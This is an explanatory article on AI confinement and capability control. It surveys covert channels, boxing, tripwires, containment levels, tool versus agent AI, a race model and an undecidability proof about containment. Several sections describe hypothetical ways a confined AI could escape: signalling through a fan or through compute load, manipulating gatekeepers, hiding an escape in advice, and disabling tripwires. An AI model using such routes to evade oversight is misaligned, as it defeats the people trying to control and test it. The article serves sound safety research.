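# Capability control and AI confinement: what isolation costs in usefulness and what the proposals have achieved

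## What it means to confine an AI system

Capability control is a family of methods that limit what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, whatever its goals. The main method is confinement, in which developers run the system so that it can exchange information with the outside world, or act on it, only as they have authorised. Some writers call this "boxing" or "containment", and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat all three terms as synonyms. Confinement is older than modern AI, and so is the main worry about it, which is that restrictions tight enough to make a system safe let little useful work out, and loosening them to make it useful may make it unsafe.

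Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI research assistant that reads papers, writes and runs code, and proposes experiments, and does most of this better than its developers. They do not know whether it shares their aims. It may be pursuing the research they want, or it may have picked up some other goal in training and do good research only because that keeps it running. Its behavior could look the same in either case for a long time.

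Alignment is work on an AI system's aims, so that its goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Capability control leaves the aims as they are and closes off the routes by which a bad aim could do damage. For example, a laboratory might deny the system an internet connection and access to the laboratory's accounts, and have a person read every output before anyone acts on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this division its usual form in a book about superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. He calls alignment "motivation selection", and *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) describes four forms of it. Developers might write the right rules in directly, give the system a procedure for working out its own standards, start from a mind with good motives and make it more intelligent, or motivate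 the system to keep to a small sphere of activity.

The last of these, which Bostrom calls domesticity, is close to capability control. An assistant that doesn't want to leave its box normally behaves like one that can't, and the difference appears when the confinement fails. Danaher points out that domesticity also depends on the system's idea of a small impact matching ours, which is itself an alignment problem.

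Capability control is attractive because the laboratory does not have to know whether its assistant is well-meaning. But for the same reason, the restrictions limit a well-meaning assistant as heavily as one that is not. The resulting loss of usefulness is the wanted work that the well-meaning assistant can no longer do or does worse.

### Lampson's problem

The idea of confinement comes from ordinary computing. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that somebody else owns. Designers already knew how to keep such a program away from files the customer had not opened to it. It was harder to stop the program from passing the data it had legitimately received back to its owner, and Lampson called this the confinement problem. Such leaks are more difficult to notice than wrong answers because they generally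 leave no trace. Lampson wanted a solution that would prevent any program from leaking once confined, but he did not promise that the program would still work, so the original statement of the problem already allowed for a loss of usefulness.

Lampson sorted possible leaks by the kind of channel they use. Some go through storage, such as a file that the service writes and its owner later reads. Some go through legitimate channels, which carry the service's intended outputs. For example, the owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the exact amount can encode something about the customer. Restricting the form of bills reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. The rest go through covert channels, which nobody meant to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it computes, which changes the speed of the whole machine,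 and another program on that machine can detect the change. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory, the mathematics of reliable communication, will get a message through as long as the effect is not zero.

The simplest remedy is what Lampson called total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He judged this rule "quite impractical", because even routine operating system services can carry a signal. In his workable version, a confined program may call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are also confined. The customer determines what goes into every remaining channel, including the bill, much as a buyer works out the sum on a purchase order and the seller accepts or refuses it. The operating system then enforces the customer's specification, which may mean slowing the program down or generating unnecessary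 disk traffic to mask a signal. Lampson conceded that enforcement may take a lot of resources. For a customer willing to accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

He also doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own list contained only the ones he had been able to think of. This limitation matters more as the confined program becomes better at finding other channels.

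### From programs to AI

Twenty years later the proposal was revived for machines of greater than human intelligence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reports that Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, thought people could confine such machines and safely examine and use their results. Vinge thought it impractical to confine a mind that runs far faster than its keepers. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof" version of the singularity, the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Vinge had predicted. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, recounts that Chalmers wanted the first AI systems kept in simulated worlds until people understood how they tend to behave, though he granted that a perfectly leakproof world would be "impossible, or at least pointless".

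Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then connected this discussion to Lampson's. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), he defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless whoever is in charge of the confinement authorises it. He took the two kinds of channel from Lampson. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he gives a modern example of each. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a cooling fan becomes a covert one if the AI controls it and uses it to signal in Morse code. Yampolskiy thinks it unlikely that anyone can confine an AI securely for the long term, and offers his protocol as a way to gain researchers some time.

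The problem changed between 1973 and 2012, though its wording hardly did. Lampson's leak needs an outside accomplice, the owner who waits for the data, whereas the research assistant can do without one if it can persuade the person reading its answers to act for it. Confinement now has to protect anything the assistant might affect, rather than one customer's records.

Another difference is how much protection a cap on leakage gives. If a channel carries at most *C* bits per message and *n* messages pass, then at most *nC* bits escape, and Lampson's easier remedy is to make that product small. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts this bound but argues that it does not limit the harm. Suppose a service program holds a loan applicant's file and can leak a single bit. An ordinary program has no basis for choosing one bit of the file over another.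 A program that reasons about its situation, and shares enough background with its owner for both to know which question matters, can use the bit to reveal whether the applicant is likely to default, which does most of the damage to that applicant.

On this view a cap on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three further things is true:

- the sender is not strategic, meaning that it does not choose what to leak for its effect;
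- sender and receiver lack the shared background that would let them settle on a damaging fact without discussing it;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact, that is, the number of bits needed on average to convey it.

Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it assumes a cooperating receiver outside. That assumption suits an assistant that can pass notes to another copy of itself, but not a lone assistant whose only reader is a wary human. A tight cap on output still does what Lampson wanted when the harm depends on moving a lot of data, as in the theft of a very large file. It doesn't stop short, consequential answers, which are much of what people want from a research assistant.

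### Bostrom's four classes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) sorted capability control into four classes. One of them, boxing, is confinement in the strict sense, placing the system in an environment where it cannot cause harm. For the assistant, this means no network, a narrow text channel, and a person standing between its suggestions and the laboratory's equipment. Boxing has the same weakness that Lampson ran into. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, an AI must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate.

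Incentive methods arrange an AI system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals, whatever they are, without restricting what it can do. Law and reputation do this for people with bad motives. Suggestions for AI include offering it cryptographic rewards that it cannot award to itself, and making it discount future rewards so steeply that a long plot is never worth the near-term risk of detection. A stranger variant, "anthropic capture", relies on the AI suspecting that it lives in a simulation and behaving as the simulators would reward. These methods work only while the developers can notice misconduct and can withhold something the system has no other way of getting, and neither is a safe assumption about a superintelligence.

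Stunting limits the system's own abilities or the information that reaches it. The laboratory might train the assistant on chemistry and withhold everything about computer security. The right amount of stunting is hard to find, because an assistant too limited to be dangerous may also be too limited to help. *Superintelligence 13* adds that a strong AI may infer much even when it appears to have little access to information.

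Tripwires don't restrict a system until something goes wrong. The developers run covert checks on the assistant's behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing, and a result past a set limit triggers a shutdown. They can add bait, such as a file of passwords that a research assistant has no reason to open. Babcock and colleagues object that an AI might try to bypass or remove its tripwires, and that they would be useless in a system with full control of its own hardware. They propose further confinement, with internal boundaries that keep the system from disabling the tripwires or learning which ones exist. Tripwires therefore depend on boxing, and to some extent stunting does too, because the system must be kept from obtaining the information withheld from it.

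Bostrom insisted that developers put some of these controls in place before a system reaches superintelligence. The order matters because a system already beyond its developers' control can refuse to be confined.

### The tools and the plan

Developers build boxes largely from standard security tools. A sandbox is a software environment that limits which files, networks and programs the code inside can reach. A virtual machine is a simulated computer running inside a real one, so the program inside uses simulated hardware. An air gap is the physical isolation of a computer from outside networks.

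Sandboxes and virtual machines were not built to hold a very capable adversary. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years, at a rate suggesting many more to come. The products have changed since, but the argument does not depend on any particular flaw. An air gap avoids this problem but does not protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware from tampering. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended combining dissimilar mechanisms, so that a single flaw would not defeat the containment as a whole. They also distinguished light, medium and heavy containment. Under heavy containment, the system must be unable to send a message complex enough to manipulate the person who reads it.

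They also worried about the opposite failure, in which a container is secure but so awkward that a researcher sooner or later breaks something security-critical to get around a limitation. A loss of usefulness can therefore reduce safety, so it is worth measuring even for someone who cares only about safety.

Most proposals confine a system first and then widen its access as developers come to trust it. Hardly anyone proposes to keep the research assistant in heavy containment permanently. In the laboratory's case, the assistant might begin by answering questions about papers the developers have chosen, then run code in a sandbox, and much later get a network connection. Chalmers's simulated worlds served this purpose. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, expects prudent teams that have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at a human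 level on most cognitive tasks, to test it heavily before use. A container gives them somewhere to do this. The 2017 guidelines treat containment as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust safety properties, such as having learned what humans value or not resisting correction. A system with both properties would not need a container, but the guidelines consider developers very unlikely to get them right at the first attempt.

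In the first stage, the box has to hold until testing ends, and the tests have to show how the assistant would behave with more access. The assistant also has to be useful while confined, because a laboratory that gets too little from it may end the confinement early. Even if this laboratory is patient, someone less careful may build an unconstrained system that overtakes the controlled one, as *Superintelligence 13* notes.

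People have studied whether an AI system can be confined in very different ways. Vinge and Chalmers argued from what a superintelligence would be like. Such arguments can cover systems that nobody has built, but they depend on a guess about those systems. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. A proof from that theory is certain, but it concerns an idealised version of the task, so it is unclear how much of the practical problem it covers. Other researchers look for formal designs that would be safe if their assumptions held. The best known is the oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

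Experiments lack that generality but produce measurable results. In some, a person acts as gatekeeper and decides whether the confined system gets more access, while researchers observe what persuades them. Others compare how much work an AI system completes with and without a restriction. Both kinds of experiment use present-day people and systems, so their results may not carry over to a much more capable system. Developers and outside testers also publish accounts of how they confine their systems and what happened when the confinement failed. These accounts are closest to the laboratory's actual situation, but many come from the people whose precautions are in question.

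## The argument that isolation costs usefulness

A laboratory can confine an AI research assistant by restricting what it reads, says, acts on and remembers. The loss of usefulness varies widely and depends as much on the task as on the restriction. Losing internet access barely affects an assistant that is proving a theorem, but it may make one that is planning a clinical trial useless.

### Four restrictions

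Restrictions on reading keep the assistant from learning about its confinement and the people overseeing it. For Babcock and colleagues, sensitive material includes any personal information about the researchers, books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship, and manuals for the system's software and hardware. A smarter system could learn psychology from novels and work out facts about its surroundings from physics, so a thorough laboratory would have to withhold those too. The assistant would then lack access to most written material and could do little research involving people, computers or the physical world.

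How much safety comes from withholding information depends on how little a capable system needs to work out the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from a very small amount of data. Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, argued that acquiring knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. If Yudkowsky is right, withholding information makes the system less useful and adds little protection. Babcock and colleagues thought secrecy was at least feasible, because researchers control everything that a contained system learns from. That assumption fits today's language models badly, because developers train them on enormous quantities of human writing, and the models absorb a good deal of psychology and computer security before anyone confines them.

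Hiding information about people from an AI system also hinders alignment. Value learning, in which a system learns what people want and then pursues it, requires information about people's preferences, and the same information helps a system manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues allowed that some subset of it might be enough for value learning but too little for manipulation, but nobody had identified one. They expected value learning to weaken any attempt to hide facts about people, which would make other safeguards more important. This complicates the usual plan, which is to use confinement to gain time for alignment work.

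Limiting what a system can say protects the people who read its answers. *The AGI Containment Problem* considers restricting a system to a small number of multiple-choice questions, which would stop it from talking its way out but would also "severely hamper the AGI's usefulness" and make it harder to develop and study. Suppose the assistant has worked out why a series of experiments keeps failing. If it can answer only yes or no, the laboratory must think of the right explanation before it can ask about it. The laboratory would therefore miss ideas that nobody there expected, which are a large part of what people want from a very capable researcher. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy also suggest tightening the restrictions as systems become more intelligent. Past some level, an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations, and past a higher level, its developers should handle even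 its log files with great care.

Restrictions on action remove the most direct dangers, such as the assistant copying itself to other computers or using the laboratory's accounts, but a person then has to do whatever the assistant would have done. If the assistant writes a program but may not run it, someone else has to run it and report the error, so ten rounds of debugging require ten handovers. Disconnecting the whole system from outside networks is also expensive, and developers may undo it by creating their own connections to get around technical problems.

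Restrictions on memory stop the assistant from building up knowledge of its keepers, or making progress towards an escape, over many sessions. They take away almost none of its usefulness when each question stands alone, but they limit it severely on a year-long project, because it starts each session without knowing what failed in the last one unless somebody tells it. Testers may want the restriction anyway, because a system that remembers the previous test would undermine two requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem*: hardware that returns to a pristine state after every test, and tests that give the same result when repeated on the same inputs.

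All four losses are small for a narrow technical question. To factor a large number, the assistant needs the number and some arithmetic, and returns a few more numbers. It doesn't have to know who is asking, act on anything or remember the last request. A request to run a company is at the other extreme, because it requires knowledge of people, long explanations, authority to act and memory of earlier decisions.

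A system with a narrow, harmless task may still need confinement, because pursuing the task without limit could cause harm. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a hypothetical, highly capable system trained only to score well at the video game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and reach the largest score it can store. To the system, such bugs would be an ordinary part of its world, and it might go on to exploit the computer that runs the game.

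### Chalmers's leak and Vinge's advice

Chalmers, who proposed the leakproof virtual world, also explained why it could not be both leakproof and useful. To be useful, an AI has to affect people in some way. They must at least observe it, and that alone lets information out.

Chalmers's argument is correct that a system that leaks no information is of no use, but this covers only the extreme case. It doesn't follow that every gain in usefulness brings an equal loss of safety. A reliable "no" when asked whether a bridge design is sound is a single bit and may save many lives. In Schroeder de Witt's example of the loan applicant, a single bit did most of the possible damage. Neither value nor harm is proportional to the amount of information, so there may be channels that carry much of one and little of the other, which Chalmers's argument does not rule out.

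Chalmers also argued that an AI could persuade people to release it. If it knew about the people who built its virtual world, it could tell them which diseases it would cure if they let it out. He thought that a system far more intelligent than humans would get out if it wanted to and could communicate with people. Cutting off conversation would not help if it had read human texts, because it could work out its observers' psychology and behave in whatever way would make them release it. The designers therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well as out, and even then the simulated world may contain hints about the people who made it.

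This conclusion depends on a guess that a system that understands an observer can control what the observer does. Chalmers was confident of this only for systems well past the human level. He thought the prospects for confining earlier systems were better, and he still recommended virtual worlds as almost certainly safer than giving the first AI systems bodies.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that a confined AI could escape without its captors deciding to release it. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, half a minute for the masters is about a year for the prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The advice would serve the masters' own purposes,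 and they would follow it without foreseeing that it would also free the prisoner.

Thinking faster gives the prisoner more time, but no new evidence about the masters. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would reach any human insight. The masters also choose which advice to ask for. If they only request the factors of large numbers, an escape plan is hard to hide in the answer. If they ask how to rebuild their electricity grid, they will carry out long instructions they only partly understand. Vinge's claim is therefore much stronger for a general adviser than for a narrow one. But the most valuable thing a superintelligence could offer is advice that people could not have worked out and cannot fully follow.

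### A world good enough to fool it

A laboratory might try to avoid all this by keeping the assistant in a simulated world, where it would work on a simulated version of the laboratory's problem and never learn that its keepers exist. If the simulation is crude, a superintelligence may notice, and its answers may not apply to the real world. But people who could build a simulation good enough to deceive it could probably use the simulation to solve the problem themselves.

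Suppose the laboratory wants to know how a new tax would affect employment. If a simulated economy is accurate enough for the assistant's answer to apply to the real one, the laboratory can impose the tax in the simulation and watch what happens, so the assistant adds very little.

The dilemma is weaker when the difficulty lies in searching for a solution. A program that enforces the rules of chess is easy to write, but it does not play chess well. A laboratory might similarly be able to simulate how any given molecule binds to a protein, yet have far too many molecules to try. The assistant could then use the simulation to search for a suitable molecule. Babcock and colleagues make a similar recommendation to let a system interact only with a virtual environment or a mathematically well-defined domain that contains few clues about the outside world. They cite the AI that DeepMind trained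 on Atari video games as arguably an existing case.

Virtual worlds that imitate physics closely also take a great deal of computing power. A system inside one can run only as fast as the underlying computer allows, which limits how far it can improve itself. Chalmers listed this limit as a disadvantage but added that it might not be a bad thing, since it would give people time to examine the early systems.

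### Light, medium and heavy confinement

Laboratories can choose levels of isolation between fully sealed and fully open. *The AGI Containment Problem* sorts precautions by how much they burden developers, and most of the examples come from the later guidelines by Babcock and colleagues.

| Level | Cost to the developers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of using a software library | An off-switch within reach, network firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
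| Medium | A noticeable loss of speed or convenience, within the same order of magnitude | Stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, constant outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware |
| Heavy | A severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers shuffled before anyone sees them, a computation that stays encrypted while it runs, a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

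Babcock and colleagues' guidelines call confinement measures "heavy" only if developers have strong theoretical reason to think nothing could circumvent them. Light measures are meant to contain a system until its developers notice what they have built. This matters because the first system with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a project with a narrower aim. A team that thinks the breakthrough is years away will accept only light confinement.

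Babcock and colleagues expect that responsible teams will accept medium confinement if they know what they have. They do not expect anyone in a competitive field to accept heavy confinement, because it would make them fall behind. If they are right, the likely builders of a superintelligence will refuse the only measures that might, in theory, contain it.

A mechanism's category can change, however. A reliable mechanism that slows nothing down but doesn't work with researchers' usual tools counts as medium until somebody makes it compatible. Engineers can therefore reduce the usefulness lost for a given level of safety, which is why the guidelines recommend starting early.

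### Why tools turn into agents

One compromise that gives up little usefulness is to restrict only the assistant's actions. It may read widely and explain itself at length, and people carry out whatever they approve of. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended this arrangement as "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to take or ignore. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data, but the tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. He also distinguished it from a hostile mind in a box, because in his view neither calculating nor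 displaying gives it a reason to deceive.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that people will turn tool AIs into agents. His economic reason comes from Amdahl's law. If a human step takes a fraction *h* of a process's original time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if human approval takes half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. As the program gets faster, the human takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so there is more to gain from removing the human.

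People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting the other side's human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Chess is a favourable case for removing the human, because the program's goal is exactly what people want and a lost game hurts nobody. The example shows how a reviewer can lower the quality of results, but it is little help in estimating the harm a reviewer might prevent.

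Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to consult a database or the internet will usually learn faster than one that takes whatever it receives. He also gives a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave exactly like a tool. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and the proof doesn't establish how large the advantage is.

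A tool's own recommendations may also encourage people to give it more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the controller's resources as effectively as possible, and those resources include the AI itself. If the laboratory asked its assistant for the fastest way to finish a project, the assistant could truthfully recommend that it be allowed to do more of the work. This is close to the helpful advice Vinge describes, except that the assistant need not be trying to escape.

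Karnofsky had heard the objection that teams would build agents to outrace one another. He answered that someone reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to keep people from launching unsafe agents. He later became less confident in tools, though he still thought they had some potential. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explained that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, may make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool.

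Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, rejects the picture of a single agent that these arguments share. He objects that it borrows an idealised model of human decision makers, and proposes thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. But Gwern has so far been right about the economics. Agents are now ordinary products, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

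Even so, an agent can be free to act in some places and not others. A coding agent, for example, can run and repair programs inside a sandbox with no outside connection. The drift from tools to agents is an argument against banning action, but a much weaker one against limiting where an agent acts. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. He suggests that the child might limit what the hire knows or is allowed to decide and still have the company run well. Whether that is possible depends on how much the limits reduce the hire's usefulness.

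### Losing the race by being careful

Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this kind of worry into a mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

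Suppose two laboratories with *e* = 1 know each other's capabilities. The careful one has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, so it scores 0.1 and would run a 20% risk of disaster if it won. Its rival has a capability of only 0.5 but a safety level of 0.3, so it scores 0.2. The less capable laboratory wins because it took less care, and the risk of disaster is 70%.

It could respond by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, and the rival could cut again. The undercutting stops when the careful laboratory's safety reaches 0.4, because its score is then 0.5, which the rival cannot beat even with no precautions. The better laboratory now wins, at a 60% risk of disaster. In general, the leader's safety in this situation is *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead in capability over the second team.

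Lower enmity changes the result. At *e* = 0.5, the rival values the careful laboratory's 80% chance of success at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. That is more than the 0.3 it could expect from winning at its own lower level of safety, so it has no reason to undercut. The formula gives the same result, since 0.4/0.5 equals the original safety level of 0.8.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly greater risk of disaster if it wins. Cutting safety by a small *ε* raises the chance of winning by about *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. The same cut adds a risk of *ε*/*n*, because each team has one chance in *n* of winning anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. With *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half and five teams on one fifth,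 so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is the safest condition. If the two teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%.

The model assumes that each unit of precaution takes a full unit off a team's score, a rate Armstrong and colleagues chose for simplicity. They also combine every kind of precaution into one number, *s*, which covers both a well-designed box and a careful training method. The rate affects the risk of disaster. Suppose each unit of precaution took only half a unit off the score, making it *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives 2*c* − *s*, which is the original model with *µ* twice as large. For the two teams that know nobody's capability, equilibrium safety then rises from one half to 1, and the risk of disaster falls from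 50% to zero.

Nobody should take that zero literally, but it shows why the difference between medium and heavy confinement could decide whether a laboratory stays careful. This kind of reasoning can establish that a perfectly sealed system is useless, that the losses in usefulness grow with the breadth of the task, and that bearing them puts a laboratory at a competitive disadvantage, but not how large they are. Their size depends on the task and on how well engineers have built the confinement, and a laboratory can measure it only by giving the same work to a restricted and an unrestricted system and comparing the results.

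## What the undecidability proof shows about containment

If confinement were impossible, a laboratory would have no reason to measure how much it reduces an AI's usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle because it would require solving a problem that no program can solve. Their proof is valid, but it rules out less than the title of their paper, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", suggests.

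### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. One that counts to ten halts, but one that counts up from zero until it reaches a negative number never does. It is much harder to predict whether a program halts if it tries every whole number, looking for a counterexample to some conjecture. It halts only if the conjecture is false, so predicting whether it halts means settling the conjecture. Running the program doesn't answer the question unless it halts, because a program that has run for a year may finish tomorrow or never.

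The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will halt on a given input. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single procedure always finishes and gives the correct answer in every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable. If someone had written such a procedure for it, they could write a second program, called Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program halts when given its own text. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops at once if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the reverse of whatever the procedure predicts, so the procedure is wrong about at least one program.

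*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the procedure to a library catalogue that states, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. The catalogue fails on an author who looks up the entry and does the opposite, but it may still be right about every other book. Turing's result likewise allows a procedure that is right about a great many programs, but not one that is right about all of them.

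### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. The first is to compute a function called Harm(*R*, *D*), where *R* is the AI's program and *D* is its input, which may include the state of the world. Harm returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. It must work out the consequences in isolation so that it causes no harm itself. The second task, Control(*R*, *D*), is easy once the first is done. Control disables the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

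To prove that nobody can write Harm, they construct a program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which takes any program *T* and an input *I* for it. HaltHarm has two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*. This hurts nobody, because *T* is cut off from the outside world.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm never reaches the second step if *T* never halts on *I*, so it is harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

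Suppose Harm existed. Running it on HaltHarm, with *T* and *I* as HaltHarm's input, would return TRUE if *T* halts on *I* and FALSE if it doesn't. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every program and every input, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. If *T* is the search for a counterexample, for instance, Harm would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether HaltHarm is dangerous.

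To extend the proof from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI's program can simulate any other program, that its input can include any data such a program might use, and that its programming language contains an operation like HarmHumans(). They conclude that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

This is the weakest step in the argument. An AI could run any program it receives and print the result, even though its own code never uses the harmful operation. It can simulate any program, and its language contains HarmHumans(). But if printing is harmless, a checker built for this one AI can always answer FALSE and be right. The problem would become undecidable again if whether the AI did harm depended on the results of arbitrary computations, but being able to run those computations does not imply that dependence.

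### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge raised a similar objection soon after the paper appeared, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise reason about the particular programs they have written, and they can write programs that are easier to reason about. They could in principle build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

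Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs and has been used in train scheduling. They deny that it can help with a superintelligence, which they say would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input to work on epidemics, poverty or climate change. But the theorem does not show that useful work requires this much generality. A system could help with an epidemic by designing a vaccine, which requires far less input than the state of the world.

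The objection also has limits, because, as CSER concedes, a program may be predictable in principle and still too complicated to predict in practice. Today's AI systems are hard to predict because developers train them instead of writing out their rules, and so have no line-by-line account of why a system should behave well.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, says the proof works "only for arbitrary programs", but still cites it as evidence that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and grants that people can verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses. Worst-case reasoning is appropriate if the AI chooses its own code to defeat the checker, but less so if a laboratory can decline to run anything it does not understand.

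### A box that blocks everything

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". A box that blocks every program prevents all the harm those programs could do, and its control function is easy to write because it ignores its input and always answers TRUE. HaltHarm does not rule out this box, because blocking everything doesn't require determining whether *T* halts. But the box does not contain the machine under this definition, because it also stops the machine's harmless runs.

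The theorem therefore rules out a containment method that is both perfectly safe and fully useful for all programs. Perfect safety alone is possible by sacrificing useful work. This makes precise the old complaint that confinement reduces usefulness, but the theorem does not establish how much work must be sacrificed.

The proof assumes that containment works. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce it by imagining that people can already contain a superintelligence perfectly, and they ask whether experts could then test it and verify that it is harmless. The first step of HaltHarm is safe only because *T* is isolated. In an earlier version, which they circulated in 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues asked instead whether perfectly reliable control strategies could guarantee containment. In both versions, the impossible task is to predict, for every program, whether it will do harm.

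A box does not always need to predict whether a program will cause harm. It could easily confine HaltHarm, for example, by letting it run indefinitely and blocking any call to HarmHumans(). This works when the box can recognise a harmful action as the program attempts it. Real harms are seldom so easy to recognise, and some result from a series of actions that each look harmless.

### A cautious filter

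A laboratory can use a filter that passes a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless. This is a middle option between blocking every program and judging every program correctly. Suppose the laboratory's AI research assistant writes 1,000 programs, 10 of them harmful, and the filter finds proofs for 400 of the 990 harmless ones. It then blocks the other 600 programs.

| | Passed | Blocked |
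|---|---|---|
| Harmful programs | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless programs | 400 | 590 |

Requiring proof keeps out every harmful program, but the laboratory also rejects about 60% of the harmless ones. It could accept weaker evidence by also passing programs that behaved well in a long test, which might recover 500 of the 590 rejected harmless programs and let in 2 of the harmful ones. Alternatively, it could keep requiring proof and either improve the prover or ask the assistant to write programs that are easier to prove things about. Either change might raise the number of harmless programs passed above 400 without admitting any harmful ones.

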